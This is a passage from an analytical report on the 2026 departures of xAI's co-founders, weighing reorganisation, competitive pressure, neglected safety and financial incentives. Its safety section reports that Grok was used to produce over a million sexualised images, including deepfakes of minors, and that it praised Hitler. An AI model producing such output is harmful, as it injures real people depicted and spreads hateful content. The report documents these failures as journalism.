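Musk, former employees and reporters have put forward four explanations for the exits. Musk said he was reorganising the company and had to let some people go. Others attributed the exits to the pressure to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, xAI's neglect of safety, or the money and offers that the founders had elsewhere. All four explanations could be partly true, and more than one could apply to the same founder. Most of the evidence is about xAI as a place to work, with very little about why any particular founder quit.

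### Musk's reorganisation

Musk told staff at a company meeting on Wednesday 11 February, the day after Ba's farewell, that xAI would have four divisions: the Grok chatbot and its voice product, coding, the image and video generator Imagine, and Macrohard. According to Bloomberg, he said, "What matters is velocity and acceleration." The Deep Dive's *xAI Confirms Layoffs During Reorganization as Half of Founding Team Departs* reported that he also said that as a company grows, some people turn out to be "better suited for the early stages".

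Musk wrote on X that the reorganisation had "required parting ways with some people". *Elon Musk Addresses xAI Exodus, Announces Reorganization* (Gairola, 2026) pointed out that he did not say how many people he meant or whether they had left voluntarily. Nothing in his remarks shows that he meant Wu or Ba. *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026), which covered the exits and the reorganisation together for The Verge, did not report that he had dismissed either of them.

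Musk wrote that the reorganisation had happened "a few days ago", so he may have made it before Wu resigned on Monday night. None of the four new divisions was devoted to reasoning, which had been Wu's job, or to research and safety, which had been Ba's. The two men may have left because they saw no place for themselves in the new structure, or Musk may have drawn it up knowing that they were going.

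Musk's explanation fits the next departures badly. Kroiss ran the coding division, Pohlen ran Macrohard, and Zhang oversaw image generation, so founders led three of the four areas. All three had left by the end of March. If Musk thought they suited only the early stage of a company, it is odd that he had them running most of the reorganised one. The reorganisation also can't explain the departures of Kosic, Szegedy, Babuschkin and Yang, which all came before it.

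Musk had said in February that the people leaving were suited to xAI's early stage, but in March he said the company had been built wrongly from the start. He wrote on 12 March that xAI "was not built right first time around", that he was rebuilding it from the foundations, and that the same thing had happened with Tesla, according to Futurism's *Starting Over*. He also apologised to good candidates whom xAI had turned away and said he and a colleague were going back through the rejected applications, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*. Musk had been chief executive throughout, so his March account is partly a criticism of himself, and he did not say how much he blamed the founders.

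There is one report that Musk forced founders out. According to Intelligibberish's *xAI 'Wasn't Built Right'* (2026), CNBC reported that an audit by SpaceX and Tesla had "pushed out" Dai and Zhang, the two founders who had just left. If this is true, their departures would be the clearest case of Musk removing founders. But the report is second-hand, and Intelligibberish also got the number of remaining founders wrong, so the report deserves little weight by itself.

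SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in a letter that SpaceX's filing for its June public share sale left out the founders' exits and mentioned "changes in personnel" only in general terms (Bloomberg, *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, 2026). SOC argued that the exits and Musk's talk of rebuilding might have called for a test of whether xAI's assets had lost value. SpaceX did not immediately respond. SOC owns no SpaceX stock and had criticised the company before.

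### Pressure to catch up

The best evidence that xAI was behind came from Musk. He admitted at a conference that Grok trailed Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in coding, and xAI hoped to catch up by mid-2026, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"*. The Next Web (2026) reported a blunter admission, that the company's coding tools did not work. To fix them, xAI hired Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg from Cursor, a start-up with a popular coding tool.

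xAI's lag could explain Musk's impatience, but it doesn't by itself explain why anyone resigned. The evidence linking it to particular founders' departures is mainly the Financial Times's account of Ba's exit and Wayt's inference about Wu. Kroiss was in charge of coding when Musk disparaged it, and he left within weeks. This suggests a connection, but so far no one has reported that the criticism was his reason for leaving.

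Field's two sources, both former employees who spoke anonymously, found the goal of catching up uninspiring, whereas the Financial Times described demands that people found hard to meet. One source said that xAI was "stuck in the catch-up phase" and worked very fast but never produced anything that was a clear step beyond its competitors. The other said that the company made "almost zero risky bet" and would not try anything that nobody had done before. This may also have been a reason for researchers such as Wu and Szegedy, who had made their names with new methods, to leave, but neither source spoke about them.

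Part of this boredom had little to do with xAI. Vahid Kazemi, a former employee who was starting something new, wrote that all AI labs were "building the exact same thing". That might explain why someone would found a company, but not why Kosic went back to OpenAI, since by Kazemi's account he would find the same work there.

### Neglect of safety

Field's two sources criticised xAI most harshly over safety. One had left earlier in 2026 and the other before the February reorganisation, and Field identified neither as a founder. The first said that xAI had let its safety team go and that little safety review remained beyond basic filters for material such as child sexual abuse imagery. "Safety is a dead org at xAI," he said. The second said that engineers put their work straight into the public product and that for a long time no person reviewed it first. He blamed Musk, who he believed was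 trying to make Grok "more unhinged" because Musk regarded safety as a kind of censorship.

Field also noted that the organisation chart Musk posted on X showed no safety team. This supports the first source, though a small team inside a larger division might not appear on such a chart.

The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* used Field's reporting to explain why the founders left, but its headline went further than Field's sources had. One source said that many people at the company were disillusioned by its disregard for safety and its focus on sexual content. Those people may include founders, but he named none.

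The image scandal gave a concrete example of the complaint. TechCrunch's *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?* reported that people had used Grok to create more than 1 million sexualised images, including deepfakes of real women and minors. In January xAI said it had disabled Grok's ability to make such images of real people. It has also asked a court to halt a lawsuit over altered images, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. One plaintiff alleges that her father used Grok to alter pictures of her as a child. Those images never appeared on X, so X's moderators could not have caught them, and any safeguard would have had to be in Grok.

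Musk responded to the criticism by saying that everyone's job is safety, according to MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026), an article on a cryptocurrency exchange's website. A reasonable argument for this is that the rest of a company may ignore a separate safety team, and that engineers who know a product well are often best placed to see how it could go wrong. But somebody still needs the authority to delay a release. If Field's second source was right that engineers released their work without review, nobody at xAI was using that authority.

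### The Kim lawsuit

Devin Kim made a similar complaint under his own name. He joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees, and began reporting to Ba that December. On 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX listed its shares, he sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, 2026) alleges that Ba fired him on 15 September 2025 in retaliation for raising safety concerns.

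Kim feared that Grok could help people make bombs or biological weapons. In July 2025 he proposed testing it more thoroughly for biological risks and training it to refuse dangerous questions. He was also studying Grok's biases with Dan Hendrycks, xAI's outside safety adviser, and concluded that it systematically discriminated against some racial groups. He sent a written report to the legal department and later presented his findings to Musk. Ba dismissed him the week he was due to present to xAI's leaders. Kim phoned Hendrycks during the dismissal meeting, and Hendrycks objected that there was no basis for dismissing him.

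Kim's lawyers allege in the complaint that Ba called AI safety "useless" and said that AI would "kill us all anyway", so he just wanted to build superintelligence as fast as possible. They also allege that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a coding model, Grok Code 1, to avoid tests that European rules required, until Musk stepped in.

These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit. Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026) reports that xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to questions about them. Hendrycks could be an important witness, since he heard part of the dismissal and argued with Ba about it later that night. But he is no longer disinterested, because his Center for AI Safety named Kim its president shortly before the suit.

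Kim's lawyers and Field's sources agree that xAI neglected safety but disagree about who was responsible. Field's second source blamed Musk, while Kim's lawyers say Musk expected proper testing and Ba ignored him. Because Kim accuses Ba of retaliation, he has a reason to show that Ba was defying Musk. But his lawyers do not fully clear Musk. They trace Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025 to clumsy instructions meant to correct a supposed bias in the model, and write that Musk wanted Grok to reject whatever he saw as "woke". The two accounts also differ about the safety team. Field's source says xAI let the team go, while Kim's lawyers say most of its members left after Kim was dismissed.

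If the allegations are true, Ba was the main obstacle to safety, so he did not resign in protest over it. The complaint gives more support to the idea that he had lost Musk's confidence. Three days before the dismissal, Musk allegedly told Kim that he had asked Ba to name a single rubric, or marking scheme, that xAI used to evaluate its models, and that Ba could not. This account is the closest thing to evidence that Musk forced Ba out, but even if true it would not show that he did, because Ba stayed for another five months.

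Of the founders, Babuschkin most clearly connected his departure to safety, though he had only praise for xAI. There is fairly strong evidence that safety staff had good reason to be unhappy, but only weak evidence that this made any founder leave.

### Money and opportunity

Seven of the eleven founders left in the eight weeks after SpaceX bought xAI. The terms of the sale made leaving easier. Under SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. Current and former staff could instead take $75.46 in cash for each vested share (one they could keep after leaving). The two options were worth the same at $526.59 per SpaceX share, the price the agreement used for tax purposes.

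Employees of a private company often cannot easily sell their shares, so a cash offer matters to them. Staff had until 27 February to choose. Because the offer covered former staff, Wu and Ba could resign more than two weeks before the deadline and remain eligible.

Unvested xAI shares, however, became unvested SpaceX shares on the same schedule, which gave people a reason to stay. Start-ups commonly spread vesting over four years. If xAI did so for its founders, those who left in early 2026 gave up roughly their last year of vesting.

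Taking SpaceX stock turned out better than taking cash, at least by the time of the public offering. SpaceX split each share into five in May and expected to sell the new shares at $135, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). At that price, one old xAI share was worth about $96.73, or 28% more than the cash offer. But people with vested stock did not have to stay at xAI until the listing to benefit from that gain.

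The co-founders also had other opportunities. The Next Web reported that Meta offered leading AI researchers packages worth up to $300 million over four years. Investors were also investing heavily in new companies such as Babuschkin's River AI. Field noted that the sale gave employees with shares more money to live on while they tried their own ideas. Field found several doing so, including a group behind Nuraline, an AI infrastructure company.

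The explanation based on money and job offers applies to the most departures, since founders who left in 2024 and 2025 also had other work lined up. It is also the least specific, because people who like their work often turn down money and offers that would let them leave. Kosic, Szegedy and Babuschkin did not need the SpaceX deal to leave, and Wu had no publicly known job to go to.

### How other laboratories compare

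OpenAI announced eleven founders, including Musk, in December 2015. By August 2024 only three remained: Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Wojciech Zaremba. Thinking Machines Lab, which the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati launched in February 2025, lost three co-founders in less than a year, one to Meta and two to OpenAI. By contrast, all seven people who founded Anthropic in 2021 were still there at the start of 2026.

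AI companies often lose founders, even quickly. xAI is unusual because it lost every founder except its chief executive within three years of its launch. Rivals and investors were also courting researchers at Anthropic, so competition for talent alone can't explain xAI's greater losses.

Musk had an unusual degree of control over xAI. SpaceX's merger agreement records that xAI had a single director when it approved the sale, and that Musk signed for xAI as its president. According to one of Field's sources, staff made many release decisions in a company-wide group chat that included Musk. A founder who disagreed with him about speed or safety could argue, but had little formal power to overrule him.

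### The founders and the four explanations

In the table, a report of a founder's next job counts as a press report for the opportunity explanation, though it shows only that he had other work lined up. Wu's and Zhang's mentions of a "next chapter" count as direct statements, though vague ones. Yang reportedly left because of illness, which fits none of the four explanations. "No evidence" means that no available statement or report connects the founder with that explanation. It does not rule the explanation out.

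| Founder | Reorganisation | Pressure to catch up | Neglect of safety | Money and opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Press report: returned to OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Press report: left to work on formal mathematics |
| Igor Babuschkin | No evidence | No evidence | Press report: a suspicion based on timing | Direct statement: starting an investment firm |
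| Greg Yang | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Yuhuai (Tony) Wu | No evidence | Press report: Wayt's inference | No evidence | Direct statement: "next chapter" |
| Jimmy Ba | No evidence | Press report: Financial Times | No evidence | No evidence |
| Toby Pohlen | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Zihang Dai | Press report: second-hand | No evidence | No evidence | Press report: later co-founded Epochal |
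| Guodong Zhang | Press report: second-hand | No evidence | No evidence | Direct statement: "next chapter" |
| Manuel Kroiss | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Press report: later co-founded Epochal |
| Ross Nordeen | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
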